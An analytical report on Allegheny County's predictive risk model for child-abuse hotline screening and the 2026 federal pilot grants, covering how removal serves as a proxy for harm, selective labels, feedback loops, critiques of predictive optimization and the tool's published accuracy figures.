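# Lessons from algorithmic child welfare screening for delegating public decisions to AI

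## How hotline screening works and how risk scores entered it

Algorithmic child welfare screening uses statistical models to help child protection agencies decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. These models, which agencies call predictive risk models, use records that government offices already hold to estimate how likely a later event is, often a child's entry into foster care. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, began using the first such tool at its hotline in August 2016. Several other counties and cities followed, and in 2026 the federal government began paying states to try the method. Few uses of prediction in government have been studied and debated so much for so long, so the record is useful to anyone deciding how much of a public decision to hand to AI.

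Errors in either direction can do harm. An investigation brings a government official into a family's home, and that official can start a process that may end in the family losing a child. If the agency closes the case instead, the child may stay in danger. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites estimates that about a third of US children have some contact with the child protection system before they turn 18. Black children are 88 percent more likely than White children to go through an investigation, and more than twice as likely to enter foster care.

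### From the call to a possible removal

A referral starts when someone tells the agency that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. Some people, such as teachers, are legally required to report their suspicions, but neighbors and relatives can call too. In Pennsylvania the call goes to the state hotline, ChildLine, or to the county's own line, and state staff then place it in one of two legal categories. Allegations of abuse or severe neglect go straight to an investigation, which must begin within 24 hours, and county staff cannot close them first. These made up 17 percent of Allegheny's reports in 2015, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of the tool's founding documents. The rest are neglect referrals, which the state calls "general protective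 services" referrals. The county can screen these in, which means opening an investigation, or screen them out, which means closing them without one.

Neglect referrals need judgment because a caller who describes a filthy kitchen may have seen a child in danger or a family short of money. The screener, the hotline worker who handles the referral, has only the call and the files to go on. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied almost 80,000 neglect referrals made in Allegheny County between 2010 and September 2019. About 29 percent alleged inadequate physical care, 22 percent a caregiver's substance abuse, 11 percent a missing or inadequate home and 4 percent truancy. When the tool was new, the Associated Press (2017) wrote that reports of unsafe or unsanitary living conditions are harder to gauge than reports of violence, and that the county could not investigate every one. The county's intake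 office makes more than 80 decisions a day, according to a 2024 research summary by its Department of Human Services.

Screeners can also choose a field screen, in which a worker visits the family before anyone decides on a full investigation. Until 2016 the county required a field screen before staff could close a neglect referral involving a child of six or younger, because most deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment happen at those ages. When the county introduced the tool, it narrowed the rule to children of three or younger and added other triggers, such as a fourth referral within two years for a family it had never investigated. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services recorded this change in a footnote, but it matters for any comparison of decisions before and after the launch, because the field screen rule changed at the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who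 make such a comparison, write that to the best of their knowledge the launch was unrelated to other changes in the screening process.

A screened-in referral passes to an investigator in a regional office. The investigator visits the home, talks to relatives and teachers, may gather medical information, and must finish within 60 days. At any point the investigator and a supervisor may open a case, which can mean monitoring, voluntary or compulsory services or, as a last resort, asking a court to remove the child. In the sample that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, the county screened in 44 percent of neglect referrals. A removal followed within three months in 5 percent of all the referrals, and in 9 percent of those the county investigated.

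After a supervisor approves the screener's recommendation, nobody tells the screener whether the investigator found a child in danger, or whether a family whose referral the office closed came to harm. Without this feedback, screeners have little chance to get better at the job.

### Judgment and checklists

Before August 2016, Allegheny's screeners used no formal assessment tool. The county had spent years joining its separate agencies' records in a Data Warehouse, where a screener could look up a parent's arrests, a child's earlier time in foster care, or a household's use of mental health, drug treatment and homeless services. But screeners had neither the time to read all of it nor guidance on how to weigh it. The tool's designers gave the example of a father's recent criminal case, which might determine the decision in one child's referral but go unread in another's. Supervisors could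 not check whether a screener had looked at the records.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that, under the old process, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The risk rankings appear to come from the model itself, applied to old referrals after the fact. If so, the figures measure how often screeners and the model disagreed, and they are evidence against the screeners only to the extent that the model was right. The complaint about inconsistency is better supported, since nothing in the old process would have made two screeners treat the same file alike.

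Most American agencies had already tried to solve that problem with manual risk assessments, on paper or electronically. A worker answers a fixed set of questions about the family, and preset weights turn the answers into a risk level. The best known is Structured Decision Making; about two-thirds of states use some version of it, and most of the others have their own checklists. With a checklist, a worker can see which answer decided the result. But it has to be short enough to finish quickly, so it leaves things out, and some answers depend on the worker's impressions, which lets bias back in. Workers also make mistakes filling it out, and few agencies have tested whether the weights suit their own population.

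According to the county's summary, a California study by Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues compared the state's manual Structured Decision Making risk tool with a model similar to Allegheny's. The researchers took the 7 percent of children the model ranked highest and a group of the same size that the manual tool classed as very high risk. In the model's group, 75 percent of children entered foster care, compared with 50 percent in the manual tool's group. The gap is wide enough to take seriously, but Putnam-Hornstein also helped design Allegheny's tool, and foster care placement is itself a decision made by the system the model is meant to inform.

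### What the Allegheny tool does

Allegheny County asked for proposals in 2014, with foundation funding, and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand that included Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California. The county had not decided at first where to use a model, and it chose the hotline in mid-2015. Before the launch, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill reviewed the plan's ethics and judged it acceptable. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's current public description, calls that review independent, but the 2017 methodology report lists both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the contract. Much of the following description comes from a 2026 study that Rittenhouse wrote with Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who both know the system well and have a stake in it.

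The screener runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, or AFST, after taking down the allegation, confirming the names and adding anyone else in the household. The software gathers linked county records on everyone named in the referral: the alleged victim, other children, parents, other adults in the home and the alleged perpetrator. These records cover earlier referrals and child welfare cases, past and present dealings with the courts, the jail and other county services, and details from the child's birth record. Race is not an input. To build the first version, the designers analyzed nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014. They started with about 800 candidate variables and used more than 100 in the finished model.

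The model uses these inputs to estimate, for each child in the home, the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The event a model learns to predict is called its target variable, and this one is easy to misdescribe. On its public page, the county describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years." But removal is an official response to suspected harm. Some children suffer harm that no court hears of, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

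The software converts each estimate into a score from 1, the lowest risk, to 20, the highest. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. A household with four children has four chances of a high score, so large families will tend to get higher displayed scores than small ones, even when the estimates for each child are similar. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals involving Black children tend to list more children, and more young ones.

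The display depends on the score and the children's ages. When the top score is 18 or more and a child younger than 16 lives in the home, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The software automatically sets the referral to be screened in, and a supervisor must explicitly approve closing it. When the score is low and no young children live in the home, the screener sees a "Low Risk Protocol" notice, also without a number, and a recommendation to screen out. A screener who disagrees can send the referral for investigation without asking anyone. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and decides.

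Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, and they work in regional offices, away from the central intake unit. The county wanted them to judge a home by what they find there. This separation also helps researchers, because a high score cannot directly influence an investigator's decision to recommend removal. It can still affect removals by changing which families investigators visit.

The county has changed both the model and the rules around it several times, so a finding about "the AFST" is always a finding about one version:

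| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Version 1 starts. It predicts two events, a new referral and a removal. Scores of 18 or more trigger a default to investigate. |
| November–December 2018 | Version 2 replaces it, with new data sources, a new display and new weights. It predicts removal only. |
| January 2019 | The designers adjust the model after a change in the available data. |
| July 2019 | Version 3 starts. |
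| In force by April 2024 | High-risk protocol: score of 18–20 and a child younger than 16. Low-risk protocol: score of 1–12 and every child aged 7 or older. |

The county dropped re-referral as a target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. For example, a neighbor who repeatedly calls about a noisy family makes re-referral likely, but those calls are little evidence of danger. The weights in Version 2 came from LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the influence of weak predictors and sets many of their weights to zero.

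The low-risk rule has changed the most. An earlier version covered only scores of 10 or below in homes where every child was at least 12, and at first it applied to about 4 percent of referrals. By 2024 it covered scores up to 12 and children as young as 7. Officials needed no new statistics to expand the rule. They decided to accept a recommendation to close in more cases, and for younger children, based on the same model's output.

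### Degrees of delegation

These rules delegate to different degrees within one office, and the practical way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the worker does nothing. A score of 15 is information, because nothing happens to the referral until a screener decides. The low-risk notice is a recommendation, which the screener can reject alone. The high-risk notice sets a default, which takes effect unless a person changes it with a supervisor's agreement. The AFST makes no automatic decisions, which would take effect with no chance for anyone to step in. Abuse referrals in Pennsylvania do go to investigation automatically, but a statute requires this, and the model's score plays no part.

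The labels officials use can hide where a rule falls on this scale. The county called the high-risk rule "mandatory screen-in" in its early documents, yet supervisors overrode it in about a quarter of the cases it covered. The low-risk notice is more than advice, because the software fills in "screen out" for the screener to accept or change, according to a 2024 account by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Agencies favor the phrase "decision support," which can describe either a bare number or a default, even though a tired worker can simply ignore a number but must do extra work to change a default.

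Four terms recur in disputes about such systems. Human oversight means that a person can check, correct or stop a system's output before it takes effect. In Allegheny, the screener and the supervisor have that job. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person, usually a parent, to learn of a decision, see the reasons for it and get it changed. A feedback loop arises when a model's effect on decisions changes the data its designers later use to retrain or evaluate it. This could happen in Allegheny because a high score makes an investigation more likely, and most removals begin with an investigation. Legitimacy concerns both whether the people subject to an agency have reason to accept its authority and whether they do.

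### How the tools spread

The research began in New Zealand, where Vaithianathan and colleagues proposed in 2013 that child protection adopt the kind of risk models hospitals already used. Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties, Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas, followed Allegheny. Oregon, New York City and Northampton County in eastern Pennsylvania also adopted models. Some agencies have since dropped their tools. In December 2025, nine years after Allegheny's launch, StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, still counted only a handful of adopters.

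By then the federal government had begun promoting predictive tools. On November 13, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025), telling the health secretary to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI in child welfare. The order's three stated purposes are recruiting and keeping foster caregivers, matching them with children, and directing federal money to where it does most good. Hotline screening is not among them, but it was taken up by the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which funds state child welfare programs. ACF held a roundtable with 21 state and local agencies in December 2025 and published an issue brief the following March. The brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), lists hotline screening first among the uses and says the manual tools most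 agencies rely on have "minimal predictive accuracy."

On May 28, 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered $6 million for pilot projects using predictive analytics in child welfare. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reported the offer along with long-standing criticisms of such tools over surveillance and bias. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics in Child* (2026), ACF's head, Alex Adams, said that counties had tested promising uses and that the agency now wanted to scale them up to states. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply. A statewide model is a harder project than Allegheny County's, which relies on unusually complete county records and one central intake office.

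*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), sets out the terms for ten planned awards of $400,000 to $600,000, each for three years. A winning agency must test and validate its model, monitor it over time, explain how it will recalibrate the weights, and show how it will set and review risk thresholds, including when staff may override them. It must also involve families and community groups in design and oversight, evaluate the project, and share what it learns. The project requirements do not oblige agencies to tell families they have been scored or to offer them an appeal. Reviewers could award up to 120 points, including 40 for organizational capacity, 10 for the evaluation plan, and 10 for joining, or promising to join, A Home for Every Child, the broader ACF initiative on which the grants build. Through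 that initiative, ACF hopes to have a foster home available for every child who needs one by keeping more children out of care, placing the others better, and moving them into permanent homes sooner.

ACF also forbids grantees to spend the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research on those subjects. But the same notice gives applicants credit for experience with "ethical and equity considerations" and bias mitigation, and the March brief lists smaller disparities as a benefit of these models. An agency that wanted to use its grant to check whether its model makes more mistakes about Black families than White ones would have to guess whether the ban applies.

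ACF received 21 applications. The Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions to Advance Use of Predictive* (2026) lists the winners, named in August 2026: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. The list includes none of the early adopters' states. Adams told StateScoop that every project was about "decision support, not decision making" (*ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*).

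Only some of the ten will score hotline calls. Others will work on foster placements, finding children permanent homes or cutting paperwork. Nebraska plans a statewide platform to flag children at risk before a crisis and to inform decisions on placement and reunification. It will build and maintain the system itself and avoid proprietary software, according to Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). Indiana will use its grant to match foster children with families, Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm, With AI* (2026) reported on December 1. Staff will be able to override any match they think unsuitable. States that won no grant can still go ahead, because a separate, open-ended federal fund will pay half of their qualifying costs.

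## Theory: what a model learns from an agency's own records

A state that uses its federal grant to build a screening model will probably train it on its own case files, as Allegheny did. Those files record what callers, screeners, investigators and judges did. They show what happened to a child only where one of those people looked. Several problems follow logically from this, but estimating their size requires field data.

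### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The AFST's 2017 methodology report distinguishes "latent" risk, the chance that a child comes to harm if nobody steps in, from the risk that shows up in the records. Modeling latent risk directly would have required a group of referred children whom the county then left alone for two years. Researchers who predict hospital readmissions can approximate such a group by studying patients who had no care after discharge, but child protection has no equivalent. Allegheny County had investigated about half of the neglect referrals in its files, and what happened to those families afterwards depended partly on the investigation.

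So the designers needed a recorded event to stand in for harm. Deaths and near-deaths are the hardest to dispute, but Allegheny had too few to train a model. In almost five years, 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after a referral, and screeners had closed 10 of those 21 referrals. The designers could also have used an official finding of maltreatment, but such a finding means little for neglect referrals in Pennsylvania. That left a child's removal from home, for referrals the county had investigated, and a new referral, for those it had not.

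Re-referral and removal both depend on what adults decide. A re-referral happens when someone calls in another report. A removal takes a series of decisions by the caller, the screener, the investigator and the judge. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a survey of these tools by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, compares removal to arrest. Criminal justice models use arrest as a stand-in for crime, even though an arrested person may have done nothing illegal.

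Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call this gap a target-construct mismatch. The construct is what an agency cares about, here maltreatment, and the target is what it can count. A model could predict every removal correctly and still be wrong about danger wherever the removals were wrong. Their example is a commercial health model that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need, even though very ill patients can cost little if they have poor access to doctors.

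The harm a proxy does depends on the pattern of its errors. If courts occasionally removed the wrong child at random, a model would mainly lose some accuracy. But if they removed children more readily from poor families than from rich ones in equal danger, the model would learn to treat poverty as danger. Allegheny had a version of this problem with re-referral, the target it dropped in 2018. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained that racial disproportion is greatest at the initial call, so a model that predicts calls would tend to overrepresent Black children.

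Removal is also an ambiguous proxy. Of the children in referrals that Allegheny investigated between 2010 and 2014, 13 percent entered foster care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those in referrals it closed. Screeners may have picked the right families, or investigations may have led to removals that would not otherwise have happened. Both explanations would produce the same figures, and a standard accuracy test cannot distinguish them because it measures how well the model predicts the proxy. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, would have agencies address this problem when they decide whether to build a model at all. They offer a list of questions based on the social science concept of validity, which concerns whether a measure captures what its users say it does.

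### Families nobody visited

When a screener closes a referral, nobody learns what an investigator would have found. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have an outcome, or "label," that a model can learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses the problem in symbols. Let X stand for a family's records, and let Y = 1 if investigating that family would lead to a removal. An agency wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that investigating any family with those records would lead to a removal. Its data let it estimate P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that a screener chose to investigate.

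The two probabilities differ whenever screeners act on information missing from the records. For example, two families may have identical files, but one caller sounds frightened and the other only annoyed, so the screener investigates only the first family. The model learns from cases like the first that such files often end in removal, and gives the second family the same high score.

Weighting can correct some gaps in the records. If an agency investigates one in four families of a certain type, an analyst can count each investigated family four times. This works only if the records include whatever drove the screeners' choices, and it fails for types of family that screeners never investigate, because there is nobody to count. For those cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest trusting the screeners. If a referral had less than a 5 percent chance of investigation, the researchers label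 it in the training data as one that would not have led to a removal. This assumes that experienced screeners are right when they agree so consistently.

The researchers tried this on Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. One model predicted what screeners would decide, and another predicted removal among the families whom the county had investigated. The removal model mostly gave low scores to families whom screeners would almost certainly have turned away. If selective labels were badly distorting the model, those scores should have been high. The researchers then altered the data to treat only the most obvious cases as investigated and all others as correctly closed. This time the removal model predicted poorly on the closed cases, and a test on the investigated cases alone would not have revealed the problem.

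The result on the real data is partly reassuring. Allegheny's screeners were seldom near-certain to close a referral, so few kinds of family were missing entirely from the training data. But the two models could agree and both be wrong. If screeners and investigators tended to miss the same cases, such as abuse in well-off families, both models would reproduce that error. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared bias to later work.

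### Records that grow where the agency looks

A feedback loop can begin without anyone retraining a model. The first AFST drew on each family's history over the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days, so contact with the agency can change the score on a call months later. Allegheny's Hello Baby program uses a separate model to pick out parents of newborns for extra support. Samant and colleagues note that, according to the program's own guidance, families that accept this help may be more likely to end up in a referral, because its workers must by law report any maltreatment they see. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), a study of caseworkers' notes, describes parents under heavy surveillance with little control over what the agency writes about them. Allegheny officials reply that contact does not always count against a family.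 In the first version of the AFST, receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families.

A small example shows how such records can mislead. Children in neighborhoods A and B face the same risk of maltreatment, but for historical reasons the agency has 120 records of it from A and 80 from B. The agency can carry out 100 investigations a year, and half of the investigations in each neighborhood add a new record.

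Suppose the agency divides its investigations in proportion to past records. A gets 60 investigations, which add 30 records, and B gets 40, which add 20. The totals are now 150 and 100, so the split stays at 60 to 40 next year and every year after. Suppose instead that the agency ranks the neighborhoods and sends every investigator to the top one. A then gains 50 records a year and B gains none, so each year of data seems to confirm the ranking.

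| | Shared in proportion: records in A and B | A's share | All to the top-ranked area: records in A and B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 and 80 | 60% | 120 and 80 | 60% |
| After 1 year | 150 and 100 | 60% | 170 and 80 | 68% |
| After 5 years | 270 and 180 | 60% | 370 and 80 | 82% |
| After 10 years | 420 and 280 | 60% | 620 and 80 | 89% |

With proportional sharing, the agency could catch its mistake by dividing the number of records added by the number of visits. Investigators added a record on 30 of 60 visits to A and 20 of 40 visits to B, a rate of 50% in both. The raw counts differ because they depend on how much the agency looks as well as how much there is to find. Once every investigator goes to A, the agency can't calculate a rate for B because it has no visits there.

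*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version for police patrols. Its model is an urn that starts with a red ball for every past incident in one area and a black ball for every past incident in another. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the area of that color, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 120 red and 80 black balls at the start, the curve centers on 60 percent, and about 19 runs in 20 end between 53 and 67 percent. The share almost never settles at 50 percent, which would reflect the equal crime rates.

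The error is worse when the two areas have different crime rates. If officers find crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with figures from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, the busier of two areas should have received about 57 percent of patrols, but the model sent 100 percent there.

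Child protection differs from that model because referrals come from outside the agency. Ensign and colleagues also consider crimes that residents report, which reach the police wherever officers are patrolling. Including these reports removes most of the distortion. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's equations give the 11 percent area about 54 percent of patrols, against a true share of 52 percent. The remaining distortion is mild, but this result assumes that people report crime in proportion to how much there is. If teachers, doctors and neighbors report some families more readily than others, the agency's records would keep reflecting that bias.

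Ensign and colleagues also offer a repair. If police go to an area 90 percent of the time, they should discard 90 percent of what they discover there before updating the model. In simulations, this brought the urn back to the true rates. An agency could similarly give less weight to findings about families it was almost sure to investigate.

### Scores that supply their own evidence

Critics worry most about a feedback loop created by retraining. A high score prompts an investigation, some investigations end in a child's removal, and those removals enter the next training set as evidence that high scores were right. Wang and colleagues cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argued that this loop could lead the AFST to produce the outcome it is meant to measure.

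Allegheny's choice of target weakens this loop. Its removal model learns only from investigated families, so it estimates removals per investigation, the kind of rate that was equal in the two neighborhoods. Investigating a group more often does not by itself raise that rate, but it could do so indirectly. The target includes any removal within two years, and a high-scoring family may be investigated several times in that period, with some chance of removal each time. An investigator who sees a longer file may also be warier on the next visit.

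### Help that hides the risk

Successful help distorts the data in the opposite direction. Suppose one kind of family is in real danger, but the agency nearly always investigates and its services usually work. These families would look safe in the files. If screeners followed a model trained on those files, they would close these families' referrals, and the help would stop.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, first use simulated data to show how an agency's help lowers the risk that appears in its records. In the simulation, 40 percent of cases would turn out badly without help and 4 percent with it. The agency helps 55 percent of cases, favoring the riskier ones, so the recorded rate of bad outcomes is 17 percent. An ordinary model learns to predict these recorded outcomes, but a screener needs to know what would happen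 if the agency did nothing.

Their alternative is to train the model only on cases that the agency closed. Testing it is harder, since closed cases are not typical of all cases. To estimate how often bad outcomes would occur if the agency closed every case, they average this quantity over all n cases:

ŝ₀(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π̂(X))] × (Y − ŝ₀(X))

Here ŝ₀(X) is the model's predicted risk without an investigation, T is 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it did not, Y is the recorded outcome, and π̂(X) is the estimated chance that the agency investigates a case with those records. For an investigated case, the second part of the formula is zero, leaving only the prediction. For a closed case, the formula corrects the prediction for its error, with more weight if the agency seldom closes such cases. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because only one of the two estimates, ŝ₀ or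 π̂, has to be sound. Similar formulas give error rates.

Coston and colleagues then used more than 30,000 Allegheny calls to train models that predicted a new referral within six months. The ordinary model rated the closed referrals as riskier than the ones that had ended in removal, roughly the reverse of what the county's social workers thought. The researchers also checked how well each model's scores predicted later removal. They used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case that led to removal above a random case that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary model scored 0.48 and the alternative 0.62. If screeners had investigated only the half of referrals that the ordinary model ranked highest, they would have closed nearly half of those that led to a removal. With the alternative, they would have closed 27 percent.

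These results depend on the untestable assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the screeners' decisions and the outcomes. The check also treats removal as a sign of true risk, which is problematic. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) uses simulated data, where the true risk is known, to show that the standard method underestimates risk when a model cannot use some of the information that guided earlier decisions. The errors are largest for the riskiest cases.

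None of this tests the AFST itself. The designers built its original re-referral model from closed referrals alone, which is essentially what Coston and colleagues recommend. The problem can persist in its removal model, which learns from investigated families, because services that follow an investigation may prevent a removal and make a dangerous home look safe.

### The case against predictive optimization

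Wang and colleagues include these problems in a general argument about predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and checked whether seven objections applied to eight of them, including the AFST.

They acknowledge that models have advantages over the alternatives. Written rules are crude, and governments rarely check whether they work. Human judgment is expensive, inconsistent and biased, and officials who rely on it never have to say exactly what they are trying to achieve, whereas a model has a stated goal. But the appeal of a model depends on the idea that a good prediction leads to a good decision, which is true of fewer problems than people suppose. In an example from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues,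 a weather forecast is all you need to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one does not change the chance of rain. An investigation, however, does change what happens to a family. The score also doesn't show what would help. Two families may both score 19, one because the parents are poor and the other because a parent is violent, but only the poor family needs money.

The mismatch between target and harm is another of the seven objections, and so are training data that differ from the cases a model will meet. The rest raise new points:

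- Individual lives are hard to predict, with or without machine learning.
- If removal is more common in one group than another, a model whose risk estimates are equally reliable for both cannot also have the same false positive rate in both, meaning the share of families without a later removal whom it wrongly flags.
- Giving people a real chance to challenge decisions uses up the time that the system was meant to save.
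- People react to being scored. Parents may avoid services that leave a record, and a spiteful neighbor can push up a family's score by calling the hotline.

Wang and colleagues find concrete evidence for six objections to the AFST and partial evidence for another, the limits of prediction. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to answer every objection before using one. At present, they say, critics have to prove harm afterwards. Their modest standard of legitimacy is that a system should at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. They softened the abstract in the 2024 journal version to say that the flaws cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms."

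The paper's strongest part is its argument about the burden of proof. It is less convincing as a verdict on a particular tool, because a list of objections does not show how big each problem is, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found one of them to be small in Allegheny's data. The AFST also does not fully fit the definition Wang and colleagues use, because a person makes the final decision, and they accept that their critique applies less strongly the further a system departs from that definition. They also concede that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm.

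Some of the alternatives they suggest already exist in child protection. Pennsylvania, for example, uses a simple category when it sends every abuse referral to investigation. Their proposal of partial lotteries is harder to accept where a child may be in danger, although choosing at random among borderline referrals would reveal outcomes that selective labels hide. Their point about prediction and intervention has since drawn wide support. All four, along with Amanda Coston and 30 others, co-wrote a working paper on automated systems that treat decisions as prediction problems (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

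### Replies from Allegheny, and what researchers have measured

Allegheny guards against the removal loop mainly by keeping the score from investigators and courts, although the score still affects which homes investigators visit. In 2019 the county said it would consider sharing scores with managers and supervisors of investigations, and acknowledged the danger of "reinforcing our own system behavior."

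To answer the objection about proxies, the designers compared scores with hospital records of children's injuries. A doctor treats a broken arm whether or not a screener opened a case, so this test, unlike one based on removals, uses an outcome the agency doesn't decide.

The designers' broadest reply to critics is that the tool should be compared with the screeners it assists, not with an ideal. Dare and Gambrill took this view in their ethics review. The comparison is fair for a county that has to sort its calls somehow, since screeners work from the same files and rarely learn how their cases turned out. But it leaves out the variation among screeners. Allegheny had 23 screener positions in 2019, and people with different habits investigate a varied mix of families, which lets researchers observe outcomes across the whole range of risk. The designers wanted to reduce this inconsistency,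 but it is part of what made their data usable, and it would disappear if everyone followed the model.

The masking effect of successful help has the most direct evidence of any of the loops, from the Allegheny calls that Coston and colleagues analyzed. The retraining loop remains an inference. It cannot have affected the AFST's first version, because the designers trained that model on referrals up to April 2014 and tracked outcomes for two years, stopping a few months before the launch. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) provides indirect evidence about later versions. After the county adopted the tool, removals following an investigation became less common in every risk group. A strong retraining loop should have made them more common, at least in the high-risk groups. But the county attributes the decline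 to the tool together with other changes in policy and practice, and the removal rate alone is not enough to determine what the next model learned.

The loop also depends on people acting on the scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomly varied which of two models' scores college admissions officers saw, and the officers' decisions barely changed (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*). If hotline workers responded the same way, the loop would be weak, though admissions officers face no default like Allegheny's.

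Contact with an agency creates records, which lead to higher scores, but the size of this effect is unknown. Samant and colleagues argue that this loop could quickly magnify old biases, but they don't measure how much. An agency could measure the effect by comparing the later scores of similar families whose first referrals happened to go to either a strict or a lenient screener.

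## Accuracy tests: how well the models predict harm

Before relying on a model, an agency can check how well the model predicts outcomes in cases that weren't used to build it. Developers collect old referrals with known outcomes and split them at random, often with 70 percent in a training set and 30 percent in a test set. They build the model from the training set alone, use it to score the test cases, and compare the scores with what happened to those families. The split matters because a model with hundreds of variables can fit coincidences in its training cases that won't recur.

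Developers usually summarize a model's accuracy as an AUC, which measures how well the model ranks cases. But a hotline has to choose a cutoff in that ranking, and a model with a good AUC can still misclassify many families at that cutoff.

### What a good ranking means for 1,000 families

In the Allegheny data that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, about 54 of every 1,000 neglect referrals led to a child's removal within three months. A hypothetical tool that flagged 150 of the 1,000 and caught half of the removals would be right about 27 families and wrong about 123, so fewer than one in five of its flags would be correct. It would also miss the other 27 removals.

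By the standards of the field, this would be a fairly good tool. A flagged family is more than three times as likely as the average family to face a removal, and the tool wrongly flags only 13 percent of the 946 families without one. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is about 0.79, a little higher than the AFST's. Wrong flags still outnumber correct ones because 13 percent of the large group without a removal is more families than half of the small group with one. The AUC doesn't reflect how rare removals are, because it always compares one family that had a removal with one that didn't.

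An agency can raise the threshold to reduce wrong flags, but then it misses more cases that end in removal. A flag counts as wrong here if no removal follows, though the agency may still have had good reason to investigate the family, as Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues point out in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018).

### Allegheny's published figures

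In 2017 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published an AUC of 0.76 for the removal model in the AFST's first version. Adding race would have raised it only to 0.77. The high-risk rule flagged 24 percent of referrals, and 22 percent of those led to a removal within two years, compared with about 10 percent of all referrals. So more than three-quarters of the flags were wrong by this measure, even though the county calculated these rates partly from cases that the designers had used to build the model.

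The AUC was also too high. Chouldechova's team, which included two of the tool's designers, found two mistakes in the original test. The designers had split the data record by record, so two siblings named in the same call could be divided between the training and test sets. Siblings often have the same outcome, so the training data revealed some of the test outcomes. The designers had also chosen the model's 71 variables using all the data, including the test cases. The team rebuilt the model without these mistakes and got an AUC of 0.74.

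That correction is small, but the same kind of leak can make a complex model look much better than it is. In early 2017 the designers tried a random forest, which combines the results of hundreds of decision trees. It had an AUC of 0.88 and caught 77 percent of removals when it flagged a quarter of cases, and they recommended adding it to the tool. With the corrected split, a random forest had an AUC of 0.77 and caught 58 percent. The leak is the most likely explanation for the drop, since a flexible model is good at matching a test case to its sibling in the training data.

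For Version 2, the designers kept siblings together and compared four methods. Random forest, XGBoost (another method based on decision trees) and LASSO all had AUCs of about 0.76, compared with 0.64 for plain logistic regression. The county chose LASSO, which produces a simple list of weights that staff can check and maintain. Its AUC was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others.

Version 2's high-risk rule flagged 24 percent of the referrals in the test set. Of those, 48 percent led to a removal within two years (the report's text gives 43 percent). The flagged referrals included 54 percent of all referrals that led to a removal. About 8 percent of the referrals that the low-risk rule marked for closing also led to a removal.

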